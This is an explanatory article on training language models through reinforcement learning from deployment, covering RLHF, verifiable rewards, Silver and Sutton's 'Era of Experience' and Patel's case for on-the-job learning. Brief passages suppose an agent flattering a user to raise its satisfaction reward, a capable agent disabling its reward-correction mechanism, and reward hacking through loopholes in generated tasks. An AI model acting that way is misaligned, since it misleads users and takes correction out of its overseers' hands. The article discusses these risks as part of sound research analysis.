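# Reinforcement learning from real-world deployment as the next way to train AI

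## How models are trained today and what learning from deployment would change

Reinforcement learning from real-world deployment is a proposed way of training AI systems in which a system would improve mainly through the work it does for users after release. Systems now improve mainly through what their developers do before release. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the attempt, and changes so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of language models already use a great deal of RL, but they use it before release and mostly in practice settings they have built themselves.

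### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large amount of mostly human-written text, and each adjustment makes the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as highly data- and compute-intensive and calls the result a "base model". A base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks.

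Supervised fine-tuning supplies that habit. The training text now consists of requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, used about nine million such samples. It masked out the users' messages and the output of tools, so that only the assistant's side, some 27 billion tokens, counted towards training. The model is still learning by imitation, so it can only copy what a person or another model has already written.

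The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the result that made RLHF standard: on following instructions, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to those of much larger base models.

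For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by comparing a sum with the correct answer or running tests on code, so there is no need to predict a preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the optimisation step of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verifier. When the model is an agent, which acts over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a browser, this training takes place in simulated environments. These are copies of a task setting that can be reset, and attempts in them have no effect on the outside world. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, describes such a setup in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It trained the Composer 2 model in isolated virtual machines, each able to run a full development environment, with tight controls on internet traffic. One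 cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. The reward covered succinctness and good engineering practice as well as correctness, so the line between checkable and judged rewards is less sharp than the names suggest.

The order of these stages varies. *Rufus-Air* uses eight stages of fine-tuning and RL, ending with RLHF to shape open-ended answers that no strict verifier can score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, which popularized RL for reasoning, went through fine-tuning, RL, a second round of fine-tuning on the best of its own outputs, and then RL again.

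A model's weights stop changing at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that a user who tells the model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The article counts this as a protection for now, since hostile users could otherwise push a model towards racism. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call the practice of freezing a model after training "train-then-fix". They find it throughout the history of RL, including in AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a policy that its developers held fixed during play. They object that the world keeps changing after the policy stops changing, so retraining only postpones the problem.

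### What one update does

Suppose the task is to fix a certain bug. The developer's training system gives the model the same bug several times, from the same starting point, and collects several complete attempts, or rollouts. A verifier scores each one. The system computes the average score, and then changes the weights so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average. Then it moves on to other tasks with the new weights. In symbols:

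$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x), \qquad \bar{R}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j$$

Here $x$ is the task, $K$ is the number of attempts at it, $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th attempt, and $R_i$ is its reward. The baseline $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all $K$ attempts. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them, and $\propto$ means "proportional to". $\pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ would produce the tokens of that attempt, given the task and whatever the tools returned along the way. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$ is the direction of change in the weights that most rapidly increases the logarithm of that probability. The advantage $R_i-\bar{R}$ determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite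 one, and how far.

If one attempt in four passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25. The success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all four pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO, the original version of this method, also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. Cursor dropped that step because it magnified trivial differences between equally correct attempts.

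Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show where the formula comes from. The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, in which $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a whole attempt, including the environment's responses. Nobody can sum over every possible attempt. But the identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ turns the slope of $J$ into an average over attempts that the model itself makes, and sampling can estimate an average. The logarithm then splits $p_\theta(\tau)$ into a part that belongs to the model and a part that belongs to the environment. The environment's part does not depend on the weights, so it drops out. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the attempt leaves the expected slope unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. (The group average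 does contain the attempt's own reward, but *Le Critique* (2026) shows that this only rescales the advantages, by a factor of $(K-1)/K$.)

Because the environment's part drops out, the update does not require a simulator and would also work on attempts made for real users, provided that someone can score them. The group baseline, however, needs more than one attempt at each task. With a single attempt, $K=1$, the average equals the reward and the update is zero. Users normally ask for a thing once, so training on live use needs another estimate of the expected reward, for instance from a second network that learns to predict it. The attempts must also come from the current weights or very similar ones, because the average in the derivation covers what the current model would do. Practitioners call such data on-policy, and it becomes more outdated with every update.

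### Five meanings of learning from deployment

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that fetches a customer's orders, and the assistant writes the database query by hand. She deletes it and explains that her firm always uses its own query library, so the assistant rewrites the function. Her correction stays in the model's context, the text it can read while it works, until the session ends. If nothing stores the correction, the assistant may well write the query by hand again in her next session.

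People use the phrase "learning from deployment" for at least five remedies.

| Level | What changes | For whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory or notes with fixed weights | A stored text | The developer or her firm | The next session |
| 2. Periodic retraining on logged conversations | The weights of a later release | All users | Weeks or months |
| 3. RL in simulations built from logged tasks | The weights of a later release | All users | Weeks or months |
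| 4. Frequent weight updates from live feedback | The weights that all users share | All users | Hours or days |
| 5. An individual agent that learns as it works | The weights of that one agent | Those who work with it | During the work or soon after |

At level 1, the software saves a line such as "use the firm's query library" and places it in the context of later sessions. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, notes that such text can belong to a user, a team, a whole organisation or the agent itself. Chase, whose company LangChain sells tools for building agents, adds that developers can also improve the harness, meaning the code and standing instructions around the model, without changing the model's weights. Unlike weights, notes can be carried over to a different model. In the experiments of *Learning on the Job* (2026), what one model had stored was also useful to other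 models, so a firm could keep its lessons when it changed supplier. However, the notes don't make the model itself more capable, and a note helps only if it is in the context when the model needs it.

Level 2 needs no new kind of training. If the conversation is logged and the provider is allowed to train on it, the provider can use the rewritten function as a demonstration for fine-tuning, or the two versions as a comparison for the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which model developers keep renewing the preference data and the reward models. The developer in the example would notice no change until the next release, and perhaps not even then. Her library exists at only one firm, so a sensible provider would train the model to look for an existing library first, but not to use hers in particular.

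Level 3 turns the developer's request into a training exercise. The provider copies the state of the code at the moment she asked, writes a test for the result, and lets the model attempt the task many times. The group baseline works again because the environment resets. The model can also find solutions that appear in no log, which it could not learn from retraining on conversations. However, the developer no longer takes part, so training misses any reaction of hers that the test does not capture. Cursor came close to this with Composer 2, whose training tasks ran in simulations of real Cursor sessions, in a mix that reflected the most common uses.

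At level 4, her actual session is the training data. Deleting the query counts as a low reward, and keeping the rewrite counts as a high one. The provider pools these signals with those of many other users, updates the shared weights, deploys the new version and collects reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor does this as often as every five hours. Everyone gets the updated model, so her correction is only one of very many that shape it. The model will learn habits that suit most users but will barely learn a rule that holds at one firm, and applying that rule elsewhere would do harm.

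At level 5 the firm has its own agent, and the correction changes that agent's weights. The agent then uses the library by default, without looking up a note, and the next lesson can build on this one. Other firms' agents don't change. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Products of this kind are hard to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the online-learning models companies have shipped so far all learn the same thing across millions of users, rather than different things for different users. Chase thinks each user could in theory have a small set of extra weights, but finds that in practice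 developers train for the agent as a whole. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that economies of scale also push large providers to serve many users with few models.

The levels can coexist in one product and support each other. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that RL with verifiable rewards can improve how agents use their stored experience, so changing the weights can make the notes more useful.

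### Why the levels matter

The proposal to make deployment the main source of training concerns levels 4 and 5. Memory, periodic retraining and simulations built from logs all keep the train-then-fix sequence, no matter how much data from real use they include.

Many disputes come from mixing the levels, and ambiguous terms make this easier to do. "Continual learning" is the usual name for the whole field. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) formally defines it in terms of an agent that has weights $\theta_n$ and a persistent state outside the weights, $s_n$, and learns from experience by updating either or both. By that definition, a coding assistant with a notes file is already a continual learner. It is not one by Patel's definition, which requires deployment to change the weights. "Dreaming" also has two senses. Patel uses it for a speculative method in which a model trains its weights in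 simulations it has built for itself, while Chase reports that in OpenClaw, an open agent system, it means tidying up stored notes between sessions. Lambert adds that if developers release intermediate versions of ever longer training runs, users will see a model that keeps improving and appears to learn from use, even though the improvement does not come from use.

The arguments for and against also apply at different levels. Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data, is a danger whenever weights change, but not when only a notes file does. The objection that one user supplies too little data is serious for an individual agent at level 5 but weak at level 4, where the provider pools all users' reactions. Hostile users who try to corrupt a model threaten all its other users at level 4, but mainly those who share the agent at level 5. Shared weights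 can improve by training on a single signal common to all users, such as whether they keep an edit, but this is little evidence that one firm's corrections could train an agent to know that firm's work.

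## The view that experience will overtake human data

The best-known argument for this kind of training is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Rich Sutton. It predicted in April 2025 that data from agents' own interactions will eventually dwarf the human data that AI systems use today, and that agents trained on it will surpass people in many fields. Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton supervised his doctorate. The paper builds on Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton held that the biggest leaps in AI came from machines that learned with massive computation and little built-in knowledge, and that researchers who forced their own intuitions into their programs lost out in the end.

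### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The human data that can still improve a strong model is running out.
2. A system that only imitates people cannot go far beyond what people know.
3. Further progress needs a source of data that improves as the agent improves.
4. An agent's interaction with its environment is such a source.
5. Existing methods are good enough to begin.

Silver and Sutton think developers have used most of the high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. They also say that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurement. Even if they are right, developers no longer rely on supervised learning alone. A shortage of human text is a reason to do more RL, but RL in simulated environments would also meet the need.

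Imitation is limited in two ways. Human text cannot contain a theorem that nobody has proved. And in RLHF, people who rate a suggestion before anyone has tried it will mark down good ideas they fail to recognise, so the model never learns to propose them. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with the history of physics. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments. The example is a good argument for testing ideas against something other than human opinion. It is less convincing as evidence of a ceiling on imitation, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people can combine more knowledge than any one person has.

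The data must improve with the agent because a model learns nothing more from a task it solves on every attempt. A fixed program that generates exercises will eventually reach this limit. An agent that interacts with its surroundings gets into new situations as its skill grows, so its data improves too. These surroundings can be simulated. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself in a perfect simulation of each game, so its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did.

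The claim that existing methods suffice is the weakest of the five. Silver and Sutton write that RL still needs better ways to estimate long-run value from a stream that has not ended, explore in the real world, model complex surroundings and plan over long periods. Sutton went further in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that the field had no case of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed for a possible counterexample. The essay cites one, a program that mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi in this way. Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed made the more defensible claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. He also called the lack of continual deep learning an "algorithmic gap". If he is right, today's methods are enough to start the research but not to build the agents that the essay describes.

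### What the agents would do

Silver and Sutton expect these agents to differ from current language models in four ways, which they illustrate with a health adviser, a language tutor and a scientific researcher.

The agents would act and learn over long streams of experience, not in separate conversations. A health agent would read data from a user's wearable devices for months and adjust its advice as her sleep, exercise and diet changed. A tutor would track the gaps in a student's knowledge over months or years. A science agent would pursue a goal such as a new material by analysing observations, running simulations and suggesting experiments. Each agent would try to maximise success over the whole stream, so it might take steps that bring no immediate benefit or even do some short-term harm. Such long-term goals make training harder. If a student takes her Spanish exam a year after a lesson,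 the algorithm has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions contributed to the result.

Their actions and observations would also go beyond conversation. Agents already run code and operate computers through the same screens people use. Silver and Sutton expect the science agent to monitor sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. An agent with access to instruments can find out for itself how its advice turned out, while one that can only talk has to rely on someone reporting back.

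Rewards would come from the consequences of actions. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded, and contrast them with "human prejudgement", which is a person's verdict on an action before it has had any consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging it, while a user who bakes the cake and says it tastes good is giving a grounded reward, even though it is still a human opinion. The health agent's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity, the tutor's could be exam results, and a climate research agent's could be measurements of carbon dioxide. For the agent looking for a stronger material, Silver and Sutton suggest measurements from a materials simulator, so a reward can be grounded in their sense without contact with the physical world, provided that the simulator is accurate.

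Finally, the agents would plan with a world model, which predicts the effects of an agent's actions. For example, the health agent might be choosing between recommending a local gym and recommending a podcast. Its model would predict how each recommendation would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. The agent would pick the better option, observe what happened and correct the model. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to discover ways of reasoning that don't use human language. They concede that such agents would be harder to interpret.

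### A reward that users can correct

An agent that maximised a single measurement would make a poor assistant. A user who wants to get fit does not want the highest possible step count at any cost. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a scheme with two levels, which would work like this:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, the reward function, takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with the environment and outputs a single number. For this goal, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps.
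3. The agent learns by RL to raise that number. It can do this without asking the user anything, because the devices supply fresh measurements all the time.
4. Every so often, the user says how satisfied she is. Training then adjusts the reward function so that it selects or combines the measurements in a way that serves her better.
5. The agent continues to learn with the corrected reward.

Suppose the first reward function gives most of its weight to steps. The agent learns to send the user on late walks, her step count goes up and she sleeps badly. She reports that she feels worse, and the reward function shifts weight from steps to sleep. Silver and Sutton describe the scheme in words, but it can also be written in symbols:

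$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F \mid \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\right], \qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r_\phi(g,h_t)\right]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $h_t$ is the record of interactions up to time $t$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward function with weights $\phi$. The lower level, on the right, finds the weights $\theta^*(\phi)$ that earn the agent $\pi_\theta$ the most reward under the current reward function. The upper level, on the left, searches for the reward function whose agent produces the highest user satisfaction, $F$. In practice, training would alternate between the two levels and never fully solve either.

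The scheme is appealing because a little human feedback can steer a lot of learning. It also partly avoids the limit on RLHF, because the user judges the result and not the method. She can tell that she feels fitter without understanding why the plan worked. That advantage disappears when she cannot judge the result either, for example when she asks for a contract that has to stand up in court ten years later. Since her satisfaction is the final objective, the agent could also raise it by flattering her.

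Silver and Sutton offer the scheme as one possible approach and report no experiment with it. They argue that it would be safer than a fixed reward. If an agent set out to turn the world into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it got far. They admit that this does not guarantee alignment, and their critics doubt that a capable agent would leave the correction mechanism intact.

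### AlphaProof and the meaning of experience

The essay's main evidence that the shift has begun is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, software that accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

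AlphaProof's results are good evidence that experience can outgrow human data in volume and lead to solutions that the data did not contain. They provide little evidence about deployment, because AlphaProof learned without users, in a simulated environment that can be reset freely, checks proofs with certainty and has rules that never change. Sutton made a similar distinction in the interview with Sequoia Capital. He grouped Lean, a widely used proof checker, with Go as cases where developers know in advance how each move changes the situation, and said that AI still lacks the ability to learn a model of those changes when nobody can supply it.

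The older successes on the essay's list have the same limitation. They include backgammon, poker, the video game StarCraft II and AlphaZero's new strategies for chess and Go. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the agents behind these results never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They believe this has become possible now that agents can operate computers and RL works on open-ended reasoning. They may well be right, but this is a forecast, and the essay gives no example of an agent that became superhuman through live use.

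A footnote in the essay makes it harder to say what would count as such a case. Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adding that this adaptation "may happen by any means", including in context. By this definition, a coding assistant that runs a test, sees it fail and tries something else is already learning from experience, even though its weights stay fixed. If it also saves a note for the next session, it has the beginnings of a stream. Sutton applied a much stricter standard in 2026, when Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital suggested that current assistants learn through memories and context and he replied that their weights never change. Most of today's models have not entered the era of experience by that standard, although they already belong to it in part by the essay's definition.

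### Why learning might never be finished

The essay's premises allow for an agent that gathers all its experience in simulations and stops learning before it is sold. Javed and Sutton offer a reason against this in their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They argue that this must be so because the world contains other agents. Two equally complex systems cannot fully model each other, so neither can fully model a world that includes the other.

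Every agent therefore has to work with crude approximations. A good approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in and neglects the rest. When the agent moves to another part, or its own part changes, the approximation stops fitting and the agent has to learn again. Javed compares this to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. If their brains had stopped learning at twenty, they could not have replaced the way they had walked all their lives.

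For the same reason, Javed and Sutton are sceptical of synthetic data and hand-built simulators. Sutton says a simulator is a small program and will be wrong about things that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Huang objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers built those simulators, compared them with real driving and repaired them repeatedly. His answer implies that simulation can work where a company can pay for it, but he disputes that the approach can spread to tasks for which nobody will hire such a team. He would instead have the agent learn its own simulator from experience and repair it without waiting for a person to notice the error.

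The hypothesis implies that learning never ends, but it does not reveal how much an agent loses by pausing. If the relevant part of the world changes slowly, a new model every few months may lose very little. Behdin and colleagues, the critics of the train-then-fix sequence, try to specify when continual learning is worthwhile. They adopt a definition by which a problem calls for continual RL if the best agents never stop learning. They then argue that this holds for any deployment in which the agent cannot reach the best possible behaviour but still receives a reward that rates how well it is doing. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop. A recommendation system cannot, for up to four reasons:

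- Its own actions change its surroundings, as when its suggestions alter what users like.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as the season or new regulations.
- The people in charge change its goals.
- Situations arise that never came up in training.

Proponents' clearest live example comes from ride-hailing rather than language models. In 2021 Lyft deployed an algorithm for matching drivers with riders that kept updating its estimates from the results of its own matches. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft tested the algorithm by alternating between it and the old policy in live operation, and credited it with millions of additional rides and over $30 million in extra revenue a year. The system did learn in deployment, with a measured benefit, but its decisions are narrow and Lyft can observe the results of each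 match. An AI tutor or research agent rarely gets such a clear signal.

Behdin and colleagues accept this restriction. Their argument covers only deployments with a reward that can be trusted, and they write that where there is no reward, there is nothing to learn from. They also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of adaptation, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, so the system improves only as fast as people notice its faults. This problem is more serious for a machine on another planet, which is close to an example they give, than for a language model with plenty of engineers watching it. They leave open whether adaptation within a finite context could do the same job as changing the weights.

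### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Both authors of the essay now have companies, and their plans differ on simulation and on human data.

Oak Lab follows a research programme that Sutton drew up before the essay. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) set out the programme in twelve steps, intended for the following five to ten years. Sutton considers the second step, continual deep learning, almost the most important, because it would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date. The later steps concern how an agent finds useful abstractions and plans with them. Javed and Sutton don't object to human data as a starting point. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model goes on learning afterwards. But he doesn't think Oak Lab's algorithms can simply take over an existing model, because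 they have to learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. The company would therefore train a new foundation model from scratch.

Sutton hopes for much better continual deep learning within a couple of years. The long-term target is a model with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology. Sutton reasons that if computing becomes twice as efficient every 18 months, ten years will bring a hundredfold gain, so a version that runs on 2,000 watts today would be enough. Five years, the lower end of their estimate, would bring only a tenfold gain. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept this. That is a plausible reason to start a separate company, but it also means outsiders could learn little from weak early results about whether the approach is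 working.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is much larger. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Three of the people who have since joined worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and one of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Silver wants to build a superintelligence that, in his words, "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its method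 uses no pretraining or human data and that its agents learn purely from an environment.

In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an interview with WIRED, Silver said he plans to get from games to the complexity of the real world. He would start by placing agents in simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and collaborate. He would not describe the simulations in detail. The plan fits the essay's broad definition of experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, but it fits less well with the essay's claim that earlier agents fell short because they never got from simulation to reality.

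Relying on simulation also puts Silver at odds with his co-author, who thinks that any simulator people build will be too small. If Silver's engineers design the simulated world, the design will contain human knowledge even if the training data contains no human text. It is also unclear how they would make the simulation realistic. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* attributes the quality of the simulator at Waymo, the self-driving company, to the tens of millions of miles of real driving it could be checked against. Ineffable could still show that experience can replace human data altogether, and could do so without learning from customers.

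## The view that learning on the job is the missing capability

Dwarkesh Patel reaches a conclusion close to Silver and Sutton's, but he starts from how employees learn rather than from the supply of human data, which they think is running out. Employees often contribute little in their first six months and become valuable through what they pick up at work. Language models don't improve in this way, and Patel thinks nobody yet knows how to make them do so. He makes this case in an essay on continual learning (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026).

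### What an employee learns at work

By mid-2025 Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked and what interested him, and nobody had to build them a training environment for each part of the job. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions.

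He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the teacher's notes and tries to play. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become, because the skill comes from blowing, listening and adjusting.

Models do adapt within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he showed it his own version of a few paragraphs. That understanding was lost when the session ended, and summaries preserved only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it. Better notes could fix that failure, but they would help less with a skill that nobody can put into words.

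Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that simple fine-tuning and a bit of RL would probably solve the podcast problems, and that companies just didn't offer this as an easy feature. He also thought most useful tasks ran into other limits first, such as models getting confused or being poor agents. His reply weakens the anecdote more than the argument, because someone would still have to set up training for each job or automate the setup, and Patel's point is that human workers don't need this.

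In the December essay, Patel describes a dinner where a biologist told him and an AI researcher that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel doesn't dispute this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so the classifier would serve one task in one laboratory, and the next small task would need another. He thinks a worker does a hundred such tasks a day, and that they change from day to day. He accepts that developers should teach models to use common tools, such as browsers, once for everybody, but he thinks they underrate the rest of the job: how a particular organisation fits together, how to work with its people and what tends to go wrong there.

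Patel doesn't measure how large that part is, though it matters a lot. What an accountant needs to know about one firm may fit into a few pages that a model could read every morning, but a salesman's sense of which customers don't mean it when they say no may not be written down anywhere. Patel guessed in 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, objects that models without continual learning could still have a transformational impact. The two positions are compatible, since losing anything near a quarter of office jobs would be a transformation.

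Developers buy RL environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. In December Patel also argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. The first claim is too strong, because a model may need a lot of practice before it can learn anything from real work. Patel took roughly this view six months later, when he wrote that RL with verifiable rewards had produced agents competent enough to start getting real-world experience.

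### Why a checkable result is not enough

Patel argues that using more RL to train the missing skills requires tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable by a program. A task is grindable if many agents can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be replayed. Coding qualifies because a developer can remove a feature from a program, give a thousand agents identical copies and ask each to write the feature.

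The repetition matters because current models learn very little from each attempt and need many from the same starting point to compare. Patel's examples vary both in how soon the result is known and in whether anyone can repeat the attempt:

| Task | When the result is known | Can an agent start again from the same point? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature to a program | Within minutes or hours | Yes, in a copy |
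| Order an item from a live shopping site | Within minutes | Only in a replica of the site |
| Trade at a profit for a day | The same day | No, the market has moved on |
| Win a court case | After months or years | No |
| Win an election | After months | No |
| Build a company | After years | No |

Delayed feedback is not the only obstacle. Trading gives quick and exact feedback, but a model that replays yesterday's prices can't see how other traders would have reacted to its orders.

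Patel asks what environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, or as good at building a rocket company as Elon Musk. The model would have to act in the world, wait, and then make sense of one outcome with many possible causes. He concludes that it must be able to learn from scarce and ambiguous experience, because for many skills no other kind exists. RL researchers already know this problem as learning without resets in a changing environment. The argument is weaker for the parts of a job that can be simulated. A model can practise a litigator's research and drafting in a simulation and be graded on them, but judging how a particular jury will respond to a particular witness is much harder to practise.

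The developers are betting that practice on enough grindable tasks will produce an agent that can handle the others. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he sees a hint against it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when users give it long ones. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it will hardly carry over from office tasks to building a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since Amodei was explaining how much text a model can handle well.

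### Computer use as a test of the argument

Patel's main evidence for grindability is computer use, in which an agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In June 2026 he asked why progress had been so slow when the results are so easy to check. Pretraining data includes little good visual data on computer use, and video quickly fills a model's context. But he attributed much of the slow progress to the lack of repeatable practice. A thousand agents can't rehearse the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but he thought this still took too much labour.

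Progress on short tasks had been fast. OSWorld is a test of mostly brief desktop jobs. Intelligence Indeed (2026), a Chinese automation company, reports that the best score rose from about 12% in 2024 to 72.6% at the end of 2025, just above the human reference, and to 83.6% in May 2026. It claims 90.2% in July for its own agent. Independent results are similar. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 representative OSWorld tasks and measured 91.6% for the best settings of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

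Patel was closer to the truth about long tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent must file an expense claim through an old company portal, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a message that changes the task halfway through. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the workflows, while it completed 83.5% of the tasks in a version of the older test.

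Later scores are much higher, but most of them include partial credit for unfinished tasks, and someone who wants an expense claim submitted needs the whole task done. With partial credit, Aggarwal and colleagues measured 76.9% for GPT-6 Astra on 52 of the tasks, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, lists an independent run in which Opus 5 fully completed only 31.4% of tasks.

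These results fit Patel's explanation better than his pessimism. He had predicted that computer use would improve a lot once AI could build faithful copies of applications. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, developers of specialised computer-use models often train them in large numbers of generated environments where success can be checked. So developers may simply have made computer use something models can practise repeatedly, though we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from replicas.

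Good replicas still took a lot of work to build in mid-2026. XLANG Lab built 31 websites to avoid bot detection and changing page layouts. When it asked a language model to invent tasks, the results had unrealistic files, unrelated steps and loopholes for reward hacking. A small group of trained annotators therefore produced about 90% of the final set. Test tasks need more care than training tasks, but long training tasks have the same weaknesses.

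Computer use is weaker evidence that models have to learn on the job. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* failed mostly because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Agents could learn to avoid all of these mistakes in a replica with a simulated user, without any firm's private knowledge. Agents can also fail at work that is easy to repeat. A spreadsheet is easy to copy and reset, yet the best agent on a test of building financial models passes only 15.8% of the tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*.

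### Learning from every copy at once

Patel imagines the remedy as a cycle. An agent works alongside a user for a week, then the user gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the week went well, training transfers what the agent learned into the base model's weights, perhaps by self-distillation, which trains a model to act as if certain information were in its context when it isn't. The new model can then take on work slightly beyond what it was trained for, and the next round extends its abilities again. Patel names several candidate methods for the transfer but doesn't claim that any works well enough yet.

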